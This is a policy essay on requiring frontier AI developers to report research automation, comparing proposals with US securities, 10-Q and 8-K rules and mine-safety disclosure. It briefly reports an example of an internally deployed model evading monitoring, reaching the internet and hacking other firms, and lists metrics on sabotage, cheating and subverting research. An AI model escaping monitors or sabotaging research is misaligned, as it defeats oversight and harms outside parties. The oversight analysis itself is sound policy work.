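# What securities disclosure law teaches about requiring AI developers to report research automation

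## Research automation reports today and the securities model

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI development, from ideas and code to experiments, analysis and oversight. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models, already work this way, and outsiders learn how far it has gone mostly from what developers choose to publish. In 2026 several US groups proposed requiring developers to report it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, borrows its timetable for these reports from US securities law, which requires companies that sell shares to the public to keep investors informed. Congress laid the foundations of that law in 1933 and 1934. Regulators, courts and economists have since spent decades on problems that any reporting duty raises, such as which facts to demand and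 how quickly, what to do about statements that are accurate but misleading, and how to check the numbers.

### What developers automate and why outsiders ask about it

An employee of one leading AI company used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Each environment is a practice task with a built-in score. A model attempts the task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The employee described this work at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) includes his story in its account of the workshop.

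Some AI research work is harder to automate. Toner and colleagues divide it roughly into engineering (writing and debugging code, watching experiments for crashes, assembling datasets) and science (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, deciding which ideas deserve scarce computing power, or compute), and report that AI helped most with the engineering. Later evidence suggests that AI is becoming more useful for the science too. Fist, Khan and colleagues reviewed that evidence for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (August 2026). They cite findings by the developer Anthropic that its models had rapidly become proficient at the kind of open-ended problems its own technical staff work on. At OpenAI, researchers often run several coding agents at once, but people still set priorities, assess results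 and decide what to deploy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

Outsiders care about research automation partly because faster progress would leave governments, and the developers' own staff, less time to notice a dangerous new ability and respond to it. It could also widen the gap between the models a developer uses internally and the ones it sells. Participants at the CSET workshop disagreed widely about how likely a runaway acceleration is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and worth preparing for. In the troubling scenario, research speeds up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company. When IFP looked in August 2026, public evidence had not settled whether progress was speeding up. In Anthropic's own tests, its Mythos models were on a new, higher trendline,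 while independent testing by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent change of pace.

The other concern is human oversight. Toner and colleagues doubt that people will follow everything an AI system contributes to a research project, even though doing so is possible in principle. Researchers already struggle to fully understand what today's systems produce, heavily automated research would probably produce less human-readable work, and competition pushes everyone to hurry. Speed and oversight need separate evidence. For example, the share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of speed and doesn't show whether anyone read the code.

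The evidence on both matters is thin. Toner and colleagues call it almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, and most of the reasons they give do not involve bad faith. Developers often lack a reason to spend money on collecting the information. When they do collect it, it may be sensitive, since how a developer integrates its best models into its research can be part of its competitive edge. But companies may also share selectively, to support narratives that attract investment. Toner and colleagues raise this last point tentatively, as a matter of incentives, and name no company. It is still plausible, because a developer raising money has much more to gain from reporting that its AI does most of the engineering than from reporting that its engineers have stopped checking its work.

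Developers have published more since then. In August, IFP wrote that they had begun to disclose early indications of automation, but that much of the crucial information was still inside the companies. OpenAI has said that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems "are driving research progress, inside of frontier labs". But the releases are still voluntary, and each developer decides what to count.

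### What the law requires as of December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage severe risks. The frameworks must cover models used internally, which is where research automation happens. By IFP's reading in August 2026, neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research, such as how much of the work AI does or a proxy for how closely people supervise it. In IFP's example, OpenAI's monitoring failed to stop an internally deployed model from reaching the open internet and hacking into other companies' systems, and neither law would have required OpenAI to tell anyone. But SB 53's whistleblower protections could cover an employee who reasonably believes that automated research creates a catastrophic danger.

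Americans for Responsible Innovation counted three states that had framework laws by August 2026. The group complains that these laws require a developer to publish a framework but don't guarantee that the framework is adequate.

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Toner and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the Code, like SB 53, did little to make indicators of research automation visible. They also warned that the AI Act may not apply at all to a developer's internal use of its models outside the EU.

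Congress was moving fast on the subject by the end of 2026 but had not passed a statute. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on advanced AI, which were a revised FRONTIER Act and two new bills, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The table's MONITOR and SAFE entries come from that article, and the rest come from IFP's account. CAISI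 is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI.

| Federal measure | When it appeared | Provision closest to research automation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | May 2025 | Stronger protection for employees who report security weaknesses, legal violations or dangers to the public |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | June 2026 | Reports on internal-only models, including any that shows, unprompted, an ability to materially accelerate or automate advanced AI research |
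| FRONTIER Act | July 2026, with a later revision | In the July version: public account of how the developer decides to deploy a model internally; periodic confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| MONITOR Act | Week of 4 December 2026 | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Week of 4 December 2026 | Power for CAISI to set bounds on the growth of capabilities and to require specified levels of meaningful human oversight |

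None of these provisions sets up regular reporting of automation metrics, meaning numbers or records of how much of the research AI does, how fast progress is, or how well people oversee it. The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest, but a model's demonstrated capabilities trigger its reports. A developer could file one such report and never disclose how much of its research the model went on to perform. The SAFE draft goes well beyond disclosure, since Hashim and colleagues read its oversight clause as a power to ban fully automated AI research, though most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

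According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not release it. Outsiders therefore could not check whether it covers research automation. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has also set 31 December as the deadline for developers to hire external safety auditors.

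### How US securities disclosure works

A company enters the securities system by registering. Before it offers shares to the general public, the Securities Act of 1933 requires it to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and give buyers a prospectus that describes its business, finances and risks. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 then requires it to keep filing reports. The 1934 Act also requires reports from companies whose shares trade on a national exchange and from those that have grown past set limits on assets and number of shareholders. Congress raised the shareholder limit in 2012. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) call for reversing the 2012 changes because they let large private firms stay outside the system. Whether a developer falls under the system therefore depends on how it raised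 its money, not on how capable its models are.

Companies file periodic reports at fixed intervals. The annual report, Form 10-K, contains audited financial statements and is due 60 to 90 days after the financial year ends. The quarterly report, Form 10-Q, is shorter and unaudited, and is due 40 to 45 days after the quarter ends, according to the investor site Intrinsic Alpha. Companies file current reports, on Form 8-K, after specific events. The SEC lists these events on the form (they include a major acquisition, a bankruptcy, the departure of a chief executive and a change of auditor), and companies have four business days to report most of them. The quarterly requirement is the least secure of these rules. The Trump administration was pushing to move companies away from quarterly reporting when Strauss and colleagues wrote in October 2025.

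Regulation S-K lists what the SEC requires in these filings apart from the financial statements. Its items cover the description of the business, lawsuits, risk factors, cybersecurity, and executive pay. They also require management to explain the company's results and the trends and uncertainties it knows about. Companies answer broadly the same items, so readers can compare their filings. No such list exists for research automation, so one developer may publish the share of its code written by AI while another publishes a survey of its staff.

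Many of the duties depend on whether a fact is material. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding what to do.

In addition to the required forms, companies are subject to a general prohibition on fraud, Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942. It applies to whatever a company tells the market, in a filing, a press release or an interview, in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. The rule forbids false statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to keep a statement from being misleading. The SEC can bring civil cases under it, the Justice Department can prosecute wilful violations, and investors who lost money can sue, commonly as a class. They have to show that the speaker meant to deceive or, in most courts, was at least reckless.

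An independent accounting firm examines the annual financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's position. The company pays that firm, which is an old and obvious weakness. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to register the firms that audit public companies, set standards for their work, inspect them and punish failures. The SEC oversees the PCAOB. The auditor's opinion covers the financial statements, but not most of the operating figures that a company reports alongside them, such as its number of daily users. An automation metric is much more like a count of users than like revenue, so copying the securities model wholesale would leave automation metrics unaudited.

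SEC staff review a selection of company filings, send companies questions and bring enforcement cases, but the SEC does not vouch for the filings' accuracy. Anyone can read the filings online for free, and much of the scrutiny comes from analysts, journalists, rivals and investors who profit when a share price falls.

Congress designed securities disclosure for investors, and one proposal for AI would keep that purpose. Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to issue guidance on which facts about AI are material, add a dedicated item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, require a standing section of the 10-K on AI strategy, governance, risk and dependencies, and take enforcement action against companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Disclosure would focus on material impacts rather than "abstract capabilities." Under these rules, a developer would probably have to tell shareholders how automation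 affects its costs, but it is less clear that it would have to tell anyone whether people still review what its models do.

### The Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint

A blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, says that it adapts the SEC's 10-Q and 8-K regime to the research pipeline. Developers would report on the same schedule as under securities law, but to a federal regulator, mostly in confidence, rather than to investors. Reporting is the last of the blueprint's three parts, after minimum federal standards for developers' safety frameworks and independent checks that developers meet them. Rocco's announcement for the group, *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, presents the plan in the context of recent cyber incidents involving AI at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

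The frameworks would have to address five areas of risk, including biological weapons and hacking, and automated research is the only one with its own disclosure programme. The group argues that automation could speed up every other danger until standards and inspections on a fixed cycle no longer keep up. It expects human oversight to shrink as automation grows, so it favours setting up reporting before the need becomes acute. It also wants evidence on whether using AI to improve AI leads to runaway acceleration or stalls, a dispute that outsiders cannot currently resolve.

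The duty would apply only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and have spent at least $100 million over the past year on training AI models. Only the largest training runs use that many operations, and the group intends the duty to cover no more than a handful of companies. It concedes that the number of operations is an imperfect measure of capability, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation. The regulator would therefore review the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do.

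Each quarter, a covered developer would report on four broad categories of research activity. The statute would set the categories, and the regulator would later set subcategories, measurement rules and deadlines. The blueprint names only one of the four, "safety, evaluation, and oversight", and leaves much of the design to be worked out. It gives priority to measures that an examiner can audit, above all the share of compute used for autonomous work in each category. Figures that developers estimate themselves, such as how many hours of a researcher's labour the AI replaces, would only supplement these measures. This preference makes sense because examiners can check compute use against a cluster's logs, but there are no records of the hours a researcher would have worked without the AI.

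*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) places even more emphasis on compute. It proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and service to outside customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. Lifland sees these reports as a first step towards deliberately slowing development, a more ambitious purpose than informing a regulator.

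Every quarterly filing under the blueprint would also report the state of human review. Americans for Responsible Innovation defines meaningful oversight by conditions that include these four:

- people can intervene in an AI system's outputs or actions before these enter the wider research workflow, and in practice they do;
- the volume and speed of the outputs still permit a supervisor to assess or verify each distinct automated action in substance;
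- the supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe;
- the review procedures ensure material human control over the decisions that the system makes autonomously.

Alongside the test, the developer would report auditable sampling rates, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined. These rates would not settle whether the developer meets the test's condition on volume and speed, which concerns the supervisor's ability to assess every action. Developers sample because nobody looks at every action. A developer could report that its staff examined two per cent of outputs and still maintain that the pace would have allowed them to examine the rest, and the regulator would have to decide whether to believe it. "Sufficient" information and "material" control also call for judgement, which is presumably why the group wanted a number as well.

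A developer that discovers a material change in its research automation between quarterly filings would have four business days to report it. The report would include auditable measures of the gain and describe any responses the change triggered under the developer's safety framework. The deadline comes from Form 8-K, which is workable because it lists the events that companies must report. The blueprint has no such list and does not define "material."

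The plan differs most from the securities model on confidentiality. The regulator would hold the filings under security controls that match their sensitivity, and exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act would protect trade secrets. Developers would publish summaries only for the safety, evaluation and oversight category, on the ground that this material is less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. For the other categories, people outside government would depend on an annual report that combines the developers' data. Outside readers, who do much of the checking in the securities system, would have little information to check, so the regulator would have to do more of that work itself.

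Developers would keep internal records, and if a filing warranted a closer look, the regulator could examine the developer or send in an accredited private verifier with secure access to those records. Filings would thus be examined only for cause, whereas a 10-K's financial statements are audited every year. The group would model supervision of these verifiers on the PCAOB, and admits that no healthy market for them exists yet. The findings from an examination could lead to tighter reporting duties for the developer, count in judging whether it follows its own framework, and inform the next round of standards.

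A developer would face penalties for knowingly making false statements or failing to keep the required records. Developers that found and corrected their own errors in good faith would be protected, and no developer would be penalized solely for a truthful disclosure. The blueprint is narrower than Rule 10b-5 here because it states no penalty for a filing that is accurate line by line but misleading as a whole. However, a filing with fixed contents would leave developers less room to mislead in this way than a press release does. The scheme would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

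DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported in October on a framework the group had proposed for this kind of disclosure. The framework would give the federal government a closer look at how AI is used to build new models. By then, a task force under Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

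### The Institute for Progress recommendations

IFP published its report on 6 August 2026, four days before the date on the blueprint, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The report starts from a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP found the risks uncertain and serious enough to justify preparation. It made 23 recommendations, chosen to impose little burden if the risks turn out to be small, and the first two deal with disclosure.

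The first recommendation asks developers to publish five kinds of information: general AI capabilities and the science behind them, capabilities specific to AI research, the company's own automation activities, its risk management and incidents, and the documents that describe how its models should behave. IFP wants most of this to be public. It argues that every leading developer in the United States and China probably already has the technical knowledge common to the field, so publishing it would do little to change their relative positions. IFP considers company-level facts about automation more sensitive, but thinks the public interest in them outweighs the commercial harm. It would exempt some details of cutting-edge breakthroughs, particularly those that foreign companies could not match.

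IFP makes that case but does not recommend a legal requirement to disclose the information. Its second recommendation is that Congress require disclosure only about risk management, incidents and model behaviour documents, and protect whistleblowers. IFP gives no specific reason for stopping there. The closest it comes is a criterion for all its proposals, that they avoid creating new regulatory machinery that is likely to be misused.

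Americans for Responsible Innovation would require developers to report automation metrics and would keep most of them confidential. IFP wants the metrics made public but would leave publication to the developers, with some encouragement from their employees and from industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Encouragement seems unlikely to bring out the unflattering figures. IFP itself observes that developers disclose the vast majority of this information either in a limited way or not at all, and the incentives that CSET described have not changed. IFP would also let the government observe developers directly, by giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and the power to place staff within the companies. Those staff could follow major research projects and internal deployments without waiting for a report.

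## Deciding whether to require reports and for what purpose

Leaving publication to developers, as IFP would, makes most sense if companies have their own reasons to reveal what they know. In 1981 two economists showed that under certain conditions companies do have such reasons, even when the news is bad, a result economists call unravelling. Anyone who proposes a reporting duty has to explain why developers would not disclose everything without one.

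### How silence can force disclosure

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are inside, and buyers know that the seller knows. The seller can keep quiet or be vague but cannot lie. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and states the exact number.

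Suppose five developers each know, and could report, what share of their AI-written code a person reviewed. The shares are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. Readers know these five figures but not which developer has which. They prefer more review, and they can check anything a developer publishes. If all five say nothing, readers assume each developer is at the average, 50 per cent, so the developers at 70 and 90 do better by publishing. The remaining three average 30, so the one at 50 publishes. The last two average 20, so the one at 30 publishes too. Only the developer at 10 per cent is still silent, and readers can work out its figure.

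In this world a law against lying is enough, and requiring particular disclosures adds nothing. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches a similar result for an interested party, such as a regulated firm, that chooses which data to show a decision-maker, such as a regulator. The regulator assumes the worst about whatever the firm withholds, so the firm does best by disclosing everything. But this result holds only if communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect withholding. In another version of the model, the firm reports the data that favour it and withholds the rest.

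### Why developers can stay silent

Two accounting theorists, Robert Verrecchia in 1983 and Ronald Dye in 1985, described the standard exceptions, in which a company publishes good news and withholds bad news.

Verrecchia's exception is that disclosure harms the discloser, for instance because rivals learn from it. Suppose publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 25 points in readers' estimate of its review rate. The developers at 90 and 70 still publish. The other three average 30, which is what readers would assume about any developer that stays silent. The one at 50 would gain 20 points by publishing but lose the equivalent of 25, so it stays silent, and readers cannot distinguish it from the developer at 10.

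Dye's exception can apply even when publishing is free, as long as readers are unsure whether the company has the information at all. Suppose readers think a developer's review rate is equally likely to be any of the five figures, and that there is an even chance the developer has never measured it. A silent developer may then simply have no figure to publish. Readers' best estimate of its rate works out at about 41 per cent, so a developer that has measured 30 per cent looks better if it says nothing. This exception fits AI companies well, since Toner and colleagues found that they often have little reason to collect such figures. The exception also gives a developer with poor oversight a reason not to measure its review rate.

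Readers of reports on research automation do not agree on what counts as good news, a difficulty that neither theorist considered. Grossman's buyers all prefer more apples. Milgrom calls one piece of news more favourable than another only if it leads to a higher estimate for every reader, whatever that reader believed beforehand. Suppose a developer reports that AI designed 60 per cent of its experiments. An investor may take this to mean that costs are falling, a regulator that people are losing track of the research, and a sceptic that many of the experiments were trivial. Participants at the CSET workshop disagreed in this way. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because the participants' views rest on different assumptions about how AI research works. If a developer reports nothing, readers therefore have no agreed worst case to assume about it.

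Many claims about automation are also hard to check. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that AI has made its researchers far more productive is closer to the doctor's. Where disclosure is too costly, sellers in Grossman's analysis can offer a warranty against something everyone can observe, such as a car breaking down. A developer could similarly accept liability for accidents, but this would be worth little if the harm exceeded what the company could pay.

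A fairly light mandate would solve part of this problem. The law could set a list of items and require each developer to give a figure for each one, or to state that it has not measured it or is withholding it. Readers would then know which figures were missing and whether the developer had them. Disclosure would still be costly, and people would still disagree about what the figures mean. Developers could withhold the figures that are costly to disclose, so a government that needs those figures has to compel them.

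Another reason for a mandate, which does not depend on unravelling, is that a developer deciding what to publish weighs the benefit to itself and ignores most of the benefit to others, such as a government that gets more time to prepare. In their survey of the research, *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, Leuz and Wysocki (2015) treat such effects on others as central to the economic case for regulation, but say that evidence of them is scarce.

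### What happened when governments required disclosure

Some of the strongest evidence that investors value a mandate comes from 1964, when Congress extended the reporting rules to large companies whose shares traded over the counter (through dealers rather than on an exchange). *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared these companies with exchange-listed companies of similar size and valuation, which already had to report. The over-the-counter shares did better between the proposal and the date the rules took effect. The companies most affected also returned about 3.5 per cent more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. The unusual returns stopped once the rules were in force.

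Greenstone and colleagues think disclosure made managers focus on shareholder value, and they found that operating performance also improved. Leuz and Wysocki point out that cheaper capital would produce the same pattern, and that part of the outside shareholders' gain may have been a loss to insiders. They also describe a 2011 study by Battalio and colleagues that casts doubt on the whole effect. Shares tend to rise when an over-the-counter company announces a move to the New York Stock Exchange. If the 1964 rules had already made such companies more valuable, that rise should have shrunk afterwards, but Battalio and colleagues found no significant change. Their explanation is that most of these companies already had to send certified accounts to shareholders every year. Leuz and Wysocki reply that the SEC's rules may still have mattered if they were stricter or better enforced. The doubt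 Battalio and colleagues raise applies less to AI developers, which have no comparable common report today.

The clearest evidence of costs comes from smaller companies. In 1999 regulators required every company quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, a market for small stocks, to file with the SEC. *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) found that the rule drove more than 2,600 companies, or 76 per cent of that part of the market, to the less regulated Pink Sheets, where their shares lost value and became harder to trade. Shares in companies that stayed and started filing became easier to trade, but their prices fell around the announcements of the rule, so investors seem to have expected the duty to cost more than it was worth. Shares in companies that had already been filing rose in price and became easier to trade. Bushee and Leuz suggest that this was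 because the whole market's reputation improved, which would be one of the few measured benefits of required disclosure to companies that were already disclosing. That interpretation depends on whether the small Nasdaq companies they used for comparison were a fair match.

A more recent rule gave companies a similar choice. From September 2021, brokers could publicly quote an over-the-counter share only if the company published current information. In *When Disclosure Pays*, Bartlett and Honigsberg followed more than 3,000 securities whose companies were not publishing this information when the SEC announced the rule. Roughly 800 companies began to disclose in time, and their shares rose 19.5 per cent relative to the market in the three days around the first sign that they would comply. The other companies lost their public quotes, and trading in their shares largely stopped. Even companies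 that reported no revenue gained from complying, so investors were probably paying for the continued quote as well as the information.

Filing costs that drove out tiny companies would hardly affect the few very large developers that the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover. The lesson about avoidance matters more. A company that left the Bulletin Board ended up with a worse market for its shares, but a developer that moved a training run abroad or split it between affiliates might lose very little. A statute that uses a spending or computing threshold therefore needs to count affiliates together and cover work done overseas for a domestic parent.

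### Mine-safety records in financial reports

All these rules were written for investors. Changing what companies do is a main purpose of other disclosure rules, sometimes explicitly. The European Accounting Association's *Real effects of disclosure regulation* (2017) lists examples such as environmental reporting and the disclosure of payments that oil and gas companies make to governments.

The most useful example for AI is a US disclosure rule for mines. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine had received more than 600 citations for safety violations in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site. Congress responded in that year's financial reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, by requiring mine owners registered with the SEC to include citations and injuries in their quarterly and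 annual reports. They also had to file a current report whenever an inspector issued an imminent danger order, which signals a particularly serious breach.

The mine operators had already been reporting this information to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which put it online. This let Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett study the effect of moving a record into a financial report separately from the effect of making it public. Their 2017 study compared mines whose owners had to file with the SEC with mines whose owners did not. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, puts the number of SEC-registered owners at 151. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from the university where three of the four researchers worked, reports that citations fell by about 11 per cent and injuries by 13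 per cent relative to the other mines, and that productivity fell by 0.9 per cent. The fall in citations is more convincing than the fall in injuries, because inspectors issue citations while operators report their own injuries.

Christensen and colleagues think investors caused the improvement in safety. When a danger order appeared in an SEC filing as well as on the agency's website, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when it appeared on the website alone. The median share-price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse when the citation appeared in both places. But *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, a study of coal companies, reports no market reaction to the required safety disclosures. That finding casts doubt on the investor explanation, but not on the improvement itself. Executives may have paid more attention to safety simply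 because the record now appeared in a document they had to sign.

A confidential report on automation might also improve behaviour if the explanation is executive attention, but it would lose most of the effect if the explanation is pressure from investors. The study does not separate the two. It also concerns a record that government inspectors had helped to compile, and no agency inspects AI research in that way. Everyone wants fewer injuries in mines, but investors may want more automation, so publishing the share of research that AI performs could push developers to automate faster. Publishing how much of that work people review seems less likely to backfire, though some investors might still prefer speed.

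Woody, a legal scholar, objects that rules like this one stretch the idea of materiality "to a breaking point", since they use investor protection for a social goal. Such rules also miss mines that belong to unlisted companies. Both points favour a separate statute for automation reports over a new item in the SEC's forms. A duty based on the scale of training would cover unlisted and listed developers alike, and the government would not have to justify the reports as investor protection.

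### How far to trust the evidence

Leuz and Wysocki give several reasons for caution about studies of this kind. Governments often write disclosure rules after a scandal or a disaster, when companies are changing their behaviour anyway. The mine rule, for example, followed an explosion. Comparing listed and unlisted owners isolates the rule's effect only if both groups would otherwise have reacted to the explosion in the same way, and a large listed company with a reputation to protect might have tightened safety faster even without the rule. Rules also tend to apply to everyone from a single date, so researchers can mistake the effects of other events that year for effects of the rule.

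The choice of comparison group is also a problem. If disclosure by some companies helps others, as Bushee and Leuz suggest, a study that treats those others as an unaffected comparison group will misstate the effect. Finding the same result in many studies adds little if they share the same weakness. Leuz and Wysocki conclude that researchers are still far from being able to quantify the overall costs and benefits of disclosure rules. They add that a country that adopts a rule has probably judged that the rule suits it, so good results there may not carry over to other countries. Applying findings about small-company shares to AI laboratories is a much bigger extrapolation.

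They recommend that legislators design new rules so that researchers can evaluate them later. One method is to phase a rule in, with some companies starting earlier than others. This would work badly for AI because two early filers and three late ones are too few for a statistical comparison. They also suggest, more practically, requiring companies to keep the data that a later evaluation would need and to give researchers confidential access. The first automation report could include a year or more of past records. The regulator would then have a baseline from before the duty began, although developers that expected the law might already have changed their practices.

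### Reports for governments and the public

Investors who dislike what they read in a filing can sell their shares. When many do, the price falls and managers notice, without any official having to decide anything. A report to a government agency works only if someone there reads it, understands it and has the power to act. If the purpose is early warning, the law should name the decisions the reports are meant to inform, such as when to test an internal model or tighten a safety standard, and fund staff who can interpret the figures. Otherwise the agency may collect accurate reports for years and do nothing with them.

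The test for what to report also changes, because materiality depends on what matters to investors. If a developer saved money by no longer reviewing most of what its models write, an investor might reasonably not care until something went wrong, but a regulator would want to know at once. The statute therefore needs its own standard, based on human oversight and the speed of progress rather than the company's value.

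An agency with only five developers to watch could read every report, which SEC staff cannot do, and ask follow-up questions. It could also accept technical records and long explanations that would be useless to the ordinary reader of an annual report. But it would have few companies to compare. An analyst who doubts a retailer's profit margin can check it against dozens of other retailers, while an odd figure from one of five developers may reflect a real difference in how that developer works. If even one developer misreported or escaped the requirement, the government would also lack accurate information about a large part of the industry.

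Financial reports follow accounting rules that companies and auditors share. Without similar rules for measuring automation, two developers could honestly describe identical work with very different numbers. Early reports will therefore be more useful for following one developer over time than for comparing developers. Even tracking one developer requires it to explain how it counts and to keep its method stable. Attaching automatic penalties or restrictions to a particular figure would be premature. It also makes sense for the statute to state the purpose of reporting and leave the definitions to the regulator, who can revise them as the work changes.

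### Whether a legal duty would discourage informal sharing

Several participants at the CSET workshop who had worked in government praised developers' willingness to share information informally with agencies. Toner and colleagues warn that a strict legal duty could make developers less willing to do so. Once a statement has legal consequences, company lawyers get more say over what staff may tell officials. A statute could also fix a list of questions that soon becomes outdated, whereas officials talking informally can ask about whatever has just become important.

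The securities experience gives this worry some support. The SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure, which took effect in October 2000, stopped companies from giving material information to favoured analysts or large shareholders without also telling the public. Leuz and Wysocki read the research as showing that the rule gave investors more equal access to information but reduced the amount available about some companies, particularly smaller ones and technology firms. Some of those companies lost analyst coverage. Others responded by opening their conference calls to everyone and publishing more earnings forecasts. Findings differ a good deal between studies, partly because the rule took effect around the time of the 2000 stock-market crash and shortly before the Enron scandal.

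However, unlike Regulation Fair Disclosure, a duty to file automation reports would not ban selective private disclosure, so officials could still telephone a developer's research staff. Toner and colleagues suggest keeping such channels open through informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships. If disclosure becomes compulsory, they say it could have two tiers, with detailed and sensitive information going to the government and more general reports to the public. Workshop participants mostly favoured more transparency but disagreed about how much the law should require.

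That answers only part of the objection, since cautious lawyers can restrict a conversation that the law permits. A statute could reduce this risk by keeping the list of required disclosures short and by providing that good-faith remarks in a briefing do not count as part of a filing, though a duty to report would probably still discourage some informal sharing. But informal sharing is a weak substitute for that duty because the developer chooses whom to tell and can stop at any time, and it would have most reason to stop when its oversight was getting worse.

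## Choosing and defining the metrics

A reporting law has to specify which figures companies must report, because different metrics can give very different impressions of how much work is automated. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic stated that its AI model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to the news site Infobae. In the same month, Google DeepMind reported that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Both figures could be true of a single company in a single month, because a human can steer work that an AI writes. A casual reader who missed this would conclude that Anthropic had nearly automated its engineering and Google DeepMind had barely started.

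### Fourteen candidates

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest list of automation metrics. Its 14 metrics track how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and the "oversight gap", which is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even when reviewers work as hard as ever, because AI systems give them more to review. The table groups the metrics by how a developer would collect them and includes the paper's ratings of each metric's feasibility and commercial sensitivity.

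| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on tests of AI research skills | High | Low |
| Experiments | Results of AI alone, people alone and both together on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | How often monitoring catches a model told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage or cheating | High | Low to moderate |
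| Experiments | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff accounts of AI use and productivity gains | High | Low |
| Surveys | AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operations | Defects in AI-produced work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
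| Operations | Incidents in which AI tried to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Distribution of compute | Moderate to high | High |
| Organisation | Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Organisation | Lists of what AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

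Test scores and staff surveys are easy to produce and fairly safe to publish, and companies with good results will tend to publish them anyway for marketing and recruitment. A legal duty to report is more useful for oversight metrics, which are often harder to collect and could embarrass the company.

Test scores also don't show how much of a company's research its models do, though they can show that the models are getting better at a well-defined task. For example, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. *When AI builds itself* reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, and that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves,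 and cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

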